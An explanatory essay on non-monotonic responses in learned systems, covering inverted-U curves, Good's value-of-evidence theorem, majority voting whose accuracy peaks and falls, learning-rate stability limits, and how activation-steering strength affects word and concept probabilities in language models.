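# Non-monotonic responses in complex learned systems, and what they mean for linear extrapolation

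## What does it mean for a response to reverse?

A non-monotonic response is one that changes direction. For example, increasing an input can improve the outcome up to some value and worsen it beyond that. Farmers see this with fertiliser, doctors with drugs, and researchers when they train and adjust AI systems. It matters most to people who have seen only the rising part of the curve and have to guess what comes next.

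The formula f(x) = 10√x − x shows the whole pattern, where x is the amount of the input and f(x) is the outcome. The outcome rises from 9 at x = 1 to 16 at x = 4, 21 at x = 9 and a peak of 25 at x = 25, then falls to 21 at x = 49 and 0 at x = 100. The slope, 5/√x − 1, gives the effect of a little more input. It is 4 at x = 1, a quarter at x = 16, zero at x = 25, and negative after that. The table compares this curve with one that never reverses.

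| x | 10√x − x | 30 − 126/(x + 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 9 | 21 | 21 |
| 16 | 24 | 24 |
| 25 | 25 | 25.8 |
| 49 | 21 | 27.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 28.8 |

The two formulas agree exactly at x = 1, 4, 9 and 16, and between those points they never differ by more than 0.15, which a little measurement noise would hide. By x = 100, one has lost all its gains while the other is still rising slowly towards 30. Shrinking gains alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a response is approaching a plateau or a peak.

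### The shapes and their names

A response curve is the graph of an outcome against one input while everything else stays fixed. A monotone curve never changes direction, whether it rises or falls. The right-hand column of the table shows saturation, where gains shrink towards zero without turning into losses. The curve 10√x − x is an inverted U, with a single peak, and the input value at which it changes direction (x = 25) is its turning point. A U-shaped curve falls to a single low point and then rises. Often the difference between the two shapes depends only on which measure is plotted, since the error rate traces a U whenever accuracy traces an inverted U.

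Some writers call the inverted U bell-shaped, or a bell curve. They mean its shape, not the normal distribution, the statistical bell curve that describes how often different values occur in a population. The shape doesn't have to be symmetrical. The example climbs for 25 units and takes another 75 to return to zero. The research-methods blog Data Colada defines the inverted U without a formula, as a relationship in which more x leads at first to more y, and eventually to less.

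Toxicologists have needed a stricter definition because regulators use such curves to set safe doses. *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses* (More, Benford and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Food Safety Authority, adopts a definition from an earlier review, under which a response is non-monotonic if the slope of the curve changes sign within the range of doses examined. Whether a response counts as non-monotonic can therefore depend on which doses were examined.

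The term "inflection point" is often misused for the place where a response reverses. In mathematics, it is the place where a curve switches from bending upwards to bending downwards, or the reverse. *Too Much Of A Good Thing* (2011), a psychology paper on inverted Us, uses the term for the place where a good effect turns bad. *The Too-Much-of-a-Good-Thing Effect in Management* (Pierce and Aguinis, 2013) does the same, and gives its position on the parabola y = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x² as −b₁/2b₂. That formula gives the parabola's peak, and a parabola has no inflection point.

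The confusion matters in practice because an inflection point can appear or disappear when the axis changes. On an ordinary axis, 10√x − x bends downwards everywhere. Plotted against the logarithm of x, as researchers usually plot model size and training computation, it bends upwards until x = 6.25 and then downwards. Up to that point, a reader of the logarithmic chart would see each doubling of the input bring a bigger gain than the last, even though the peak is only two doublings away. The peak stays at x = 25 on both charts, because stretching or squeezing the input axis keeps the points in the same order, so the highest point still has lower ones on both sides. Whether gains have turned into losses therefore doesn't depend on how the input axis is scaled, though whether they are accelerating partly does.

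Some changes of direction are abrupt. In *Inflection Points, Kinks, and Jumps*, Arin, Minniti and colleagues (2022) distinguish between smooth curves, kinks (where two straight lines meet at an angle), and jumps (where the outcome suddenly rises or falls at a single input value). Near a smooth turning point, the slope shrinks before it changes sign, which gives a careful observer some warning. At a kink, the slope can go from positive to negative without flattening first. A jump need not be a reversal, because the outcome may drop once and then continue rising. Researchers commonly look for curvature by adding a squared term to a regression, but Arin and colleagues point out that this assumes a continuous bend and will miss both kinks and jumps.

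### A reversal belongs to an input, an outcome and a range

Saying that an input "has an inverted U" is incomplete, because whether the response reverses depends on which output is measured. In the formula, total output, 10√x − x, peaks at x = 25. Output per unit of input, 10/√x − 1, has no peak and falls steadily as x increases, from 9 at x = 1 to 4 at x = 4 and 1 at x = 25.

Language models provide a real example of a single input producing three shapes of response. At each stage of processing text, a model computes a long list of numbers called its activations. Researchers can average the activations over texts that display some trait, subtract the average over texts that do not, and add a multiple of the resulting direction to the activations while the model runs. The multiple is the steering strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026)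 derives the effects of changing this strength in a simplified model, then tests the results on eleven language models with traits such as joy, depression and evil.

They measured three outcomes. As steering strength increased, the probability of most individual words related to the trait rose, peaked and then fell, while the probability of a few words kept rising. The probability that an answer displayed the trait, as judged by a second language model over repeated samples, mostly rose along an S-shaped curve and levelled off, though in some cases the output degenerated into punctuation and the curve no longer had that shape. Cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, was lowest with no steering and rose in a U-shape as steering increased in either direction, flattening out at large strengths.

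So whether stronger steering "reverses" depends on which outcome one cares about. The trait itself comes close to saturating, while the use of one particular word will probably follow an inverted U. For general performance, someone who steers only in the positive direction sees no U, because its low point, where performance is best, is at zero steering and every positive strength is worse.

That last observer has cut off half the curve, but the choice of range can hide a reversal in less obvious ways too. Suppose three researchers study 10√x − x without knowing the formula. One collects data from x = 1 to 9 and reports a strong positive effect. Another works between 9 and 49, where the outcome starts and ends at 21, and finds almost no effect. The third has data from 49 to 100 and reports a negative effect. Pierce and Aguinis argue that many contradictory findings in management research arose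 because each study sampled a different part of one curve. They add that the usual statistical correction for a narrow sample does not help, because it assumes that the relationship is a straight line, which is the assumption in question.

Fitting one line to the whole range doesn't solve the problem either. Arin and colleagues describe the resulting coefficient as something like a weighted average of the separate slopes, with unknown weights and no real meaning.

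Experiments on AI reasoning show the same dependence on range, and also a dependence on the model. Many current systems write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranked sampled answers from shortest to longest and computed accuracy at each rank. For a model it calls R1-Distill, accuracy rose with length and then fell. For another, R1-Preview, the shortest answers to the MATH set of mathematics problems were the most accurate, and accuracy declined as answers got longer. R1-Preview's accuracy may peak at a length below the shortest it produced, since an answer with no reasoning at all might well do worse, but the data show only the decline. These data also don't give a response curve in the strict sense, because the models determined the lengths of their own answers.

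### Learned systems and the inputs people turn up

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, whereas developers of a learned system choose a structure and an objective and let an automatic procedure find the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual method, deep learning. Data pass through layers of simple connected units, loosely analogous to neurons in a brain. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and during training the procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. Weights make up most of a system's parameters, of which a large language model has billions.

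Nobody chooses the individual weights in a learned system, and each output depends on a great many of them at once. A developer therefore cannot tell from the design how raising a setting will change an outcome, and has to run the system and measure. The effects of a change in an economy are similarly hard to predict, because households and firms react to the change and then to one another's reactions.

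The settings include network size, the amount of data, training time and optimisation pressure, which is how hard developers push the system towards a high value of some score. After training, developers or users can also allow longer reasoning before each answer or raise the steering strength. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone.

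Researchers have found reversals in several of them. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites five studies as evidence that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. For training time, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared two versions of the model OLMo-1B. Both were first trained on a large amount of text and then, more briefly, on following instructions. The version initially trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) did more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the version initially trained on 2.3 trillion.

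### Peaks inside and outside the tested range

A peak is not surprising by itself, because any setting that people bother to tune has a best value somewhere in the middle. Otherwise they would turn it to one end and leave it there. With vitamins and minerals, for example, too little causes deficiency and too much is toxic, so the risk of harm follows a U-shaped curve as intake increases. More and colleagues mention nutrients only to set them aside, because food regulators already work with an acceptable range with a lower and an upper limit.

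The same goes for a setting that an engineer can sweep, or try at many values while holding the rest of the system fixed. If the best result falls well inside the range tested, with worse results on both sides, the engineer has found the peak and can stay near it. But the peak may be at a different value under other conditions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the strength at which a word's probability peaks differs between prompts, and they suggest choosing the strength separately for each input. Pierce and Aguinis cite a study that found a similar pattern in people. Job performance rose and then fell with conscientiousness, and it began to fall at a lower level of conscientiousness in simple jobs than in complex ones.

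It is hard to tell whether a response reverses when the best setting in a sweep is also the largest one tried. The response may peak just beyond that setting, peak much further out, or never peak, and a straight line through the existing results will keep rising in all three cases.

Pierce and Aguinis propose that every apparently steady positive relation eventually flattens and often turns negative. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because a plateau satisfies it as well as a reversal does. Continuing past a plateau wastes effort, while continuing past a peak does damage. Their evidence is a review of eight management topics, chosen because they are central to popular subfields, so it cannot give a base rate for reversals even within management. They also acknowledge the opposing view of Hastie and Dawes, who held that linear models work well for diagnosis and prediction because most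 of the relations involved are monotone. A forecaster cannot use either position to determine which kind of curve they are dealing with.

More measurements would show whether the curve comes down beyond the tested range, but their cost varies enormously. Testing more steering strengths only requires running a finished model again. Testing more training times or model sizes requires a separate training run for each point on the curve, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody pays for a series of such systems well past the planned size just to see whether the curve comes down, so the tested range for the largest models ends where the last big run stopped.

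## Why would more of an input start to do harm?

### When extra information cannot hurt

More of an input never does harm on average when the input is free information and the person receiving it makes the best possible use of it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such a person can always expect to do at least as well by choosing after seeing new evidence as by choosing without it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and describes earlier versions by Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage.

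Hosiasson, a Polish logician, wrote in 1931 about a photographer deciding whether to travel on Sunday to a country town where he can work only in fine weather. Suppose the trip is worth 10 to him in fine weather and −10 in rain, staying at home is worth 0, and the chance of fine weather is 60%. Without a forecast, he should go, because the trip is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.

He now gets a free forecast that is right 80% of the time, in both fine weather and rain. Going when the forecast is fine contributes 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 10 = 4 to his average. Going when the forecast is rain would contribute 0.12 × 10 − 0.32 × 10 = −2, so on those days he stays home and gets 0. His average rises from 2 to 4.

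Good's proof generalizes this comparison. Let f(j, k) be what action j contributes to the average when the evidence turns out to be k. Someone who chooses without looking must take the same action for every k, and so gets at most max_j Σ_k f(j, k). Someone who looks first can take the best action for each k and get Σ_k max_j f(j, k), which is never smaller.

The two are equal when the same action is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. If the forecast is right only 55% of the time, for example, going contributes 1.5 to the photographer's average on fine forecasts and 0.5 on rain forecasts, so he goes either way and his average stays at 2. David Blackwell proved a related result in the early 1950s: if adding noise to one experiment's results reproduces those of another, no ideal decision-maker does better with the noisier experiment.

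The guarantee applies to the average, not to every occasion. On 8% of Sundays, the photographer with the better forecast sets out expecting sunshine and gets wet. The guarantee also depends on conditions, and if more information lowers the average, at least one of them has failed. If an employer makes him obey the 55% forecast, he stays at home on days when he should have gone, and his average drops from 2 to 1.5. If the better forecast costs 3, he loses money because it adds only 2. If he tries to take as many pictures as possible when he should be trying to sell them, a good forecast may only help him take more pictures that nobody buys. If his rivals hear the same forecast, they will all turn up on the same fine days and drive down the price.

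Philosophers still argue about how widely Good's theorem applies. A blog post, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how they should make decisions.

Much of the same reasoning applies to inputs other than information. A farmer doesn't lose by receiving an extra bag of fertiliser if he can leave it in the shed, but he may lose by spreading it. A response curve plots the amount applied, not the amount available. When a developer doubles the steering strength of a language model, the full amount is applied, and no part of the model can leave the excess unused.

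### Benefits that fade before the harms do

The simplest way to get a peak is for one input to have two opposing effects. In 10√x − x, the benefit is 10√x and the harm is x. One more unit of input adds about 5/√x of benefit and always 1 of harm, and the two are equal at the peak, x = 25. For any smooth benefit B(x) and harm C(x), an interior peak lies where the marginal benefit B′(x) equals the marginal harm C′(x), with the benefit growing faster just before it and the harm just after.

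The curve can turn down while the total benefit still exceeds the total harm. In this example, the peak is at x = 25, where the total benefit is 50 and the total harm is 25, and the two totals aren't equal until x = 100. Between those two points, someone who asks whether the input does more good than harm will get the answer yes, even though each added unit makes the outcome worse.

Opposing effects do not guarantee a peak. If an input x has a benefit of 10√x and a harm of 4√x, the net effect is 6√x, which keeps rising as x increases. If benefit and harm are both proportional to the input, the net effect is a straight line. The net effect peaks only if the harm added by each extra unit of input eventually exceeds the benefit it adds, either because the added benefit shrinks faster than the added harm or because the added harm grows.

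The position of the peak can be very sensitive to the harm per unit. If the harm is cx instead of x, the peak is at 25/c². Halving c from 1 moves the peak from 25 to 100, and raising it by a quarter moves the peak to 16. But at x = 1, halving c changes the outcome only from 9 to 9.5. Measurements at low inputs therefore contain little information about where the response will turn, even when the researcher knows the right formula.

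Several reversals in AI systems fit this description. Optimising a stand-in score improves real quality up to a point, after which raising the score further lowers quality. Pushing a model towards a particular word makes that word more likely until pushing harder boosts other words more.

### Majority voting and the mix of questions

An average can also rise and then fall even if none of the individual cases does. Language models choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers. In majority voting, or self-consistency, a developer draws several answers and keeps the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that accuracy "improves monotonically" with the number of answers, and gives the example of the model PaLM-540B, which scored 56.5% on the GSM8K set of mathematics problems with one answer and 74.4% with 40.

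More votes make the most likely answer more certain to win. The guide's explanation is therefore sound for questions where the right answer is the most likely one, which it can be even if it comes up only 30% of the time, as long as the wrong answers are scattered. But if a particular wrong answer is the most likely, more votes make the right answer less likely to win.

Suppose a model answers a set of two-choice questions, of which 60% are "easy" and 40% are "hard". It answers each easy question correctly with probability 0.85 and each hard question with probability 0.4.

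| Answers per question | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | All questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 70.9% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 26.7% | 70.3% |
| 21 | 99.99% | 17.4% | 67.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

As the number of answers increases, accuracy keeps rising on the easy questions and falling on the hard ones, but overall accuracy peaks at five answers. By 21 answers, the entire gain from voting is gone.

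Adding votes can start to do harm because accuracy on the easy questions nears its ceiling first. Two more votes can change the result only if the count is within one vote of a tie. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the exact effect. Going from 2M − 1 votes to 2M + 1 changes the accuracy on a question by C(2M − 1, M) × [q(1 − q)]^M × (2q − 1), where q is the probability of a right answer and C(2M − 1, M) is the number of ways to choose M votes from 2M − 1. The last factor makes the change a gain when q is above one half and a loss when it is below. The middle factor shrinks with each step, but more slowly the closer q is to one half, because close counts are then more common.

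In the example, the hard questions (q = 0.4) are closer to one half than the easy ones (q = 0.85), so their losses shrink more slowly than the easy questions' gains. Going from one vote to three adds 5.4 percentage points to overall accuracy through the easy questions and subtracts 1.9 through the hard ones. The next two votes add 2.0 and subtract 1.4. The two after that add 0.9 and subtract 1.1, so overall accuracy starts to fall.

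This is consistent with Good's theorem, because majority voting is not an ideal use of the answers. With seven answers, a 4–3 split comes from a hard question 82% of the time, and the answer with three votes is then slightly more likely to be right. A decision-maker who knew the mix of questions would choose that answer and reach 71.7% accuracy, which is higher than the best possible accuracy with five answers. Majority voting gives every answer the same weight, so the extra answers lower its accuracy.

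Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found the same pattern with a real model, GPT-3.5. They drew 400 answers to each question in four multiple-choice sets, then resampled from those answers to simulate votes of different sizes. On 151 high-school physics questions, and again on 500 fact-checking questions, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes grew. When the researchers separated the questions by difficulty, accuracy rose on the easy ones and fell on the hard ones. On one of the hard questions, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer 34% of the time and one particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a large enough vote was almost certain to get it wrong.

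They also simulated different mixes of easy and hard questions, and the peak moved a long way. With probabilities of 0.65 on easy questions and 0.4 on hard ones, the best number of answers was 1 when 40% of the questions were easy, 15 when half were, and 30 when 60% were. These simulations are more reliable than the paper's general theorem. As printed, the theorem allows a peak only when easy questions are rare enough, whereas the formula above requires enough of them for the first extra votes to help.

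Forecasting such a peak means predicting the accuracy of large votes from that of small ones. Chen and colleagues fitted their own formula to accuracy at one to five answers and predicted accuracy at up to 100, with typical errors of about one percentage point or less, but they used simulated sets with only two kinds of question. Liu proves that the method can't work without some such assumption about the mix of questions. A test with five answers per question determines the accuracy of votes of up to five, but mixes that produce identical test results can differ in accuracy on larger votes, however many questions the test includes. Liu also constructs five mixes that all start at 75% accuracy with one answer. As the number of answers increases, one stays flat, one falls, one rises slowly, one rises and then falls, and one dips before climbing past its starting point.

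A forecaster can still put bounds on the gain from a larger vote. Liu (2026) shows in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that sampling two answers to each question in a set with known correct answers is enough to calculate upper and lower bounds on accuracy for a vote of any size.

Newer models gain less from voting on tests where a single answer is already usually right. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on the MATH-500 mathematics problems with one answer, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4% from 20 answers on HotpotQA, another question set. Extra answers occasionally lowered accuracy, but mostly it levelled off.

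On harder questions, voting again helped with some and hurt with others. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each answer the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond 64 times. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages rose because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points, which outweighed the losses on many others. Both averages were still rising between 32 and 64 votes, so this is evidence of opposing trends within the average but not of a peak in it. Llama's starting accuracy was also barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

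For more capable models, the evidence is indirect. Bahuguna cites a 2026 test by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. When the researchers reworded the questions without changing their meaning, 60% of the errors recurred in roughly four-fifths or more of the versions. This suggests that strong models also reliably prefer a wrong answer on some questions, although rewording a question is not the same as drawing several answers to it. Because the set contained so few of those questions, any fall in average accuracy would be small.

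### Learning rates and the limit of stability

Some inputs do harm because they make a process unstable. The standard example is the learning rate in gradient descent, the basic procedure for training neural networks. At each step, the procedure calculates how the network's loss (a measure of its mistakes) changes with each weight, then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, written η, sets how far it moves them.

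Suppose a model has one weight w, and its loss is ½hw², which is smallest at w = 0. The curvature h measures how quickly the slope steepens away from the minimum. The slope at w is hw, so a gradient descent step with learning rate η changes w to w − ηhw, which multiplies the error by 1 − ηh. Raising η speeds up learning until η = 1/h, when a single step removes the whole error. Between 1/h and 2/h, each step overshoots the minimum but still ends closer to it than before. Beyond 2/h, each step lands farther away on the other side, and the error grows without limit.

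*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a loss that depends on two weights, with curvature 20 along one and 1 along the other. The steeper direction sets the learning-rate limit at 2/20 = 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies the error in that direction by −0.8, and about 0.001% of it remains after 50 steps. At 0.11, the multiplier is −1.2, and the error grows to about 9,100 times its original size after 50 steps.

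At low learning rates, error shrinks more slowly in the flatter direction, by a fraction η at each step. Overall progress is therefore 1% per step at a rate of 0.01, 5% at 0.05 and 9% at 0.09, so a researcher who had tried every rate up to 0.09 would have seen an exact straight line. But the best rate is 2/21, or about 0.095, and a rate 5% higher than that reaches the limit.

In real networks, however, curvature changes during training. Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the full set of examples and found that sharpness, the curvature in the steepest direction, tended to rise. In one image-recognition network trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. By the formula, the largest safe learning rate fell by a factor of about 350, so a limit calculated at the start of training would have been far too high later.

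At ordinary learning rates, sharpness climbed until it reached 2/η. In one small network with η = 0.01, the weights then began to swing back and forth more and more widely, as the formula predicts, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. But sharpness then stayed at or just above the limit, and the loss kept falling over long periods while going up and down over short ones. The researchers named this regime the edge of stability. Staying below the limit was slower. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps at a rate small enough to avoid the edge and 1,000 at a larger rate that reached it.

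These experiments don't settle how the networks people actually use will respond, because developers almost never train on the full set of examples at every step. They use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small batch. Under this method, sharpness does not settle at a fixed value, although the learning rate and batch size strongly affect it. Theorists are also still working out why full-batch training keeps working at the edge of stability. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the behaviour in a simple function and proves why the final sharpness ends up just below 2/η for that function. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a new approach to the problem.

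### What complexity adds

Simple systems can have reversals too, though people often attribute them to complexity. A formula with only two terms can produce a peak, and so can a mix of two kinds of question. Complexity makes the opposing effects harder to measure separately and the turning point harder to locate.

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) separated two such effects using Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without written reasoning from the same weights. He drew eight answers to each question in five question sets. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to agree. The probability of agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on MATH-500, and it rose in all ten comparisons across question sets and model sizes. That should make voting less useful, because wrong answers are more likely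 to win a vote when they agree. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, which left fewer questions on which wrong answers could win.

Accuracy figures alone showed neither effect. Across eight models on MATH-500, voting recovered about a quarter of the accuracy still available, whether or not the models reasoned. On the other four test sets, it recovered 16% for models that reasoned and 9% for those that did not, so the two effects may cancel almost exactly only on MATH-500. Althoubi could separate them because he could turn reasoning on and off without changing the weights. Researchers can rarely isolate the effects of model size or training data as cleanly.

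The limit on the learning rate also depends on other settings, much as the peak for steering strength depends on the prompt. Momentum, for example, carries part of each training step over into the next. Cohen and colleagues show that at a common momentum setting of 0.9, the curvature limit changes from 2/η to 3.8/η in one standard version of the method and to about 1.4/η in another. The best learning rate found in a sweep with one version and one momentum setting may therefore be wrong for others. Trying every combination of ten values for each of five settings would take 100,000 runs.

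Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argued more broadly in 2023 that deep neural networks are complex adaptive systems, like ecosystems, financial markets and city traffic, in which many parts interact and adapt to one another. In a network, the parts are the weights and layers, which change together during training. Because of these interactions, the behaviour of the whole is hard to derive from the parts, and an attempt to change the system may meet resistance or set off a disproportionate response. One of his examples is a city that builds highways to relieve congestion and attracts so many new drivers that congestion gets worse. He thought the usual engineering remedies would not be enough, partly because a network is hard to divide into independent modules.

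One objection is that the analogy is loose, since neurons are not agents in the way drivers or animals are. Steinhardt replied that groups of neurons might come to behave as adaptive units, and that users and companies adapt to a model in any case. The first claim is speculative, and he conceded that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in neural networks. The second is more certain, but it is more about how people and firms react than about anything inside the network.

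One critic called the argument partly circular, because if "complex" partly means "hard to understand", we should already expect complex systems to be hard to control. Steinhardt's stated definition mostly avoids this problem because it refers only to interacting parts that adapt, though it leaves open how much interaction makes control difficult. The same critic pointed out that most of the examples involve a single attempt at control. A city whose new roads fill up can try something else and learn from each attempt. This objection is strong when trying again is easy, but weak when it requires training a leading model again.

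Interaction and feedback are reasons to distrust a straight line, but the outcome could flatten, fall or rise faster than the line. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, a network adapted to its settings. In one run, sharpness had levelled off at its limit of 200 when they cut the learning rate by a third, which raised the limit to 300. Sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped at the new limit. This interaction between the parts of the system also prevented a collapse, because it kept sharpness from rising far past the limit, where the simple formula predicts that training will fail.

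## Why does pushing a model's internal state harder stop working?

Increasing the steering strength first raises and then lowers the probability of most words related to a trait, while the trait itself mostly keeps becoming more common. A few lines of algebra explain both results. Steering too hard usually produces more of the trait, but the text is unusable.

### How steering works

For each token of text, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the list into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It then uses the logits to compute the probability of each possible next token.

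Activation steering changes the residual stream partway through the model. To steer towards joy, Taimeskhanov and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B write 500 joyful texts. For contrast, they used either 500 texts expressing the opposite or 500 texts the model under study had produced from an empty prompt. They ran both sets through the model under study and averaged the residual stream at one layer over each set. The steering vector, v, is the average for the joyful texts minus the average for the contrast texts.

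As the model reads a new prompt, steering adds αv to the residual stream at the same layer for every prompt token, where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from joy. In tests, steering still worked with only ten texts in each set.

### Why a single word's probability peaks

Suppose that steering changes every logit in a straight line, so that token z has the logit a_z + αm_z. Here a_z is the logit without steering, and m_z measures how strongly the steering vector favours that token. The model converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

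p_z = exp(a_z + αm_z) / Σ_y exp(a_y + αm_y)

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

d log p_z / dα = m_z − E[m]

where E[m] is the average of m over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains as long as steering favours it more than the average token. But steering also shifts probability towards tokens with a high m, which raises the average. The rate at which E[m] rises is the variance of m, and a variance is positive unless every token has the same m.

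As α goes from very negative to very positive, E[m] therefore rises from the smallest m in the vocabulary to the largest. A token's probability rises until E[m] reaches that token's m_z, then falls. The only exceptions are the tokens with the largest m, which always rise, and those with the smallest, which always fall. Some tokens peak at a negative α, so someone who steers only with positive α will see their probability fall from the start.

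For example, a model choosing between "okay", "happy" and "ecstatic" might have unsteered logits of 4, 2 and 0. When it is steered towards joy, m is 0 for "okay", 1 for "happy" and 2 for "ecstatic".

| α | "okay" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | "happy" or "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 91.0% |
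| 4 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% | 98.4% |

Each unit of strength α multiplies both the odds of "happy" against "okay" and the odds of "ecstatic" against "happy" by about 2.7. The probability of "happy" therefore rises while "okay" is the main alternative, then falls past α = 2, where "ecstatic" becomes the main alternative.

A straight line through the first two values for "happy" predicts a probability of about 63% at α = 4, but the actual probability is 11.7%. This error is hard to foresee from the early values because the curve gets steeper at first, from 10 percentage points per unit of strength at α = 0 to 14 at α = 1. Plotting the logarithm of the probability would help, because its slope shrinks from the start, falling from 0.85 to 0.58 over the same range.

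### Why the concept as a whole keeps rising

The last column of the table never turns down. If P is the combined probability of all the tokens that belong to a concept, then

dP/dα = P(1 − P) × (average m inside the concept − average m outside it)

P rises as long as steering favours the concept's tokens over the rest. The factor P(1 − P) is small when P is close to 0 or 1, so P rises slowly at both ends and quickly in the middle, forming an S-shaped curve.

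Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove these results for a simplified language model. Each context (the text so far) has its own list of numbers, which training can set freely. Steering changes this list, and a single matrix then turns it into logits, with no other layers in between. The vocabulary splits into separate groups of equal size, one for each concept, and each context contains tokens from only one group. A token has one probability after contexts from its own group and a lower one after all others. They also assume that the trained model reproduces these probabilities exactly.

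Under these assumptions, m_z is the token's average log probability after the contexts that express the target concept, minus its average after the contrasting contexts. It is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. The paper's Theorem 3.3 gives the single peak derived above and also shows that tokens outside the concept peak at a lower strength than tokens inside it. So over a range of strengths, unrelated tokens are already becoming less likely while most related ones are still becoming more likely.

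Theorem 3.6, which covers whole concepts, states that the target concept's probability always rises with α. The curve is expressed as the S-shaped function tanh applied to another function of α. Any smooth, steady rise between 0 and 1 can be written that way, so the theorem constrains the direction of the response more than its exact shape.

Among the other concepts, one whose tokens all have a lower m than the rest of the vocabulary always falls in probability as α increases. If a concept contains none of the tokens with the largest or smallest m, its probability tends to zero as α grows in either direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write in their commentary that this probability returns to its unsteered value, but their formula and proof both give zero. Since the probability is above zero without steering, it must peak somewhere between the two extremes.

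They tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B with 8 billion. The twelve concepts included joy, evil, lying, mathematics and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To look for peaks, they plotted the eight tokens most probable at α = 200. This leaves out any token that had peaked and vanished by then, so it probably understates how common peaks are.

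The evidence that whole concepts appear steadily more often as steering gets stronger is weaker. At each strength, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the concept was present. They describe the predicted S-shaped curve as "more often true than false". The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and more erratic when they steered an early layer. They also told the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so the curves don't show whether the writing as a whole expressed the concept.

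One apparent reversal was a measurement error. As Gemma 3 1B was steered harder towards evil, the concept's measured presence rose, dipped and rose again. The judge had been counting words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. When it was told to accept only text dominated by malice or cruelty, most of the early rise disappeared, and so did the dip.

### The cost of a small push and a large one

By contrast, the model's cross-entropy, its error in predicting ordinary text, increases for small α by α² times half the variance of m, averaged over contexts (Theorem 3.8). The increase has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model starts at the minimum of cross-entropy, where the slope is zero.

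Weak steering therefore does little damage for the effect it gives. In the three-word example, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the gain in the probability of "happy" or "ecstatic" from 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points. The rise in cross-entropy roughly quadruples, but only from 0.0008 to 0.0034. Many peaks come from this combination of a benefit that starts out proportional to the input and a harm that starts out proportional to its square. Any score that rewards the concept and penalises the damage will rise at first and may then fall.

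In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) found similar behaviour in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used a quadratic formula to predict how far steering would move the next-token probabilities from their original values, measured by KL divergence. Their predictions closely matched the measurements for random directions at 14 strengths.

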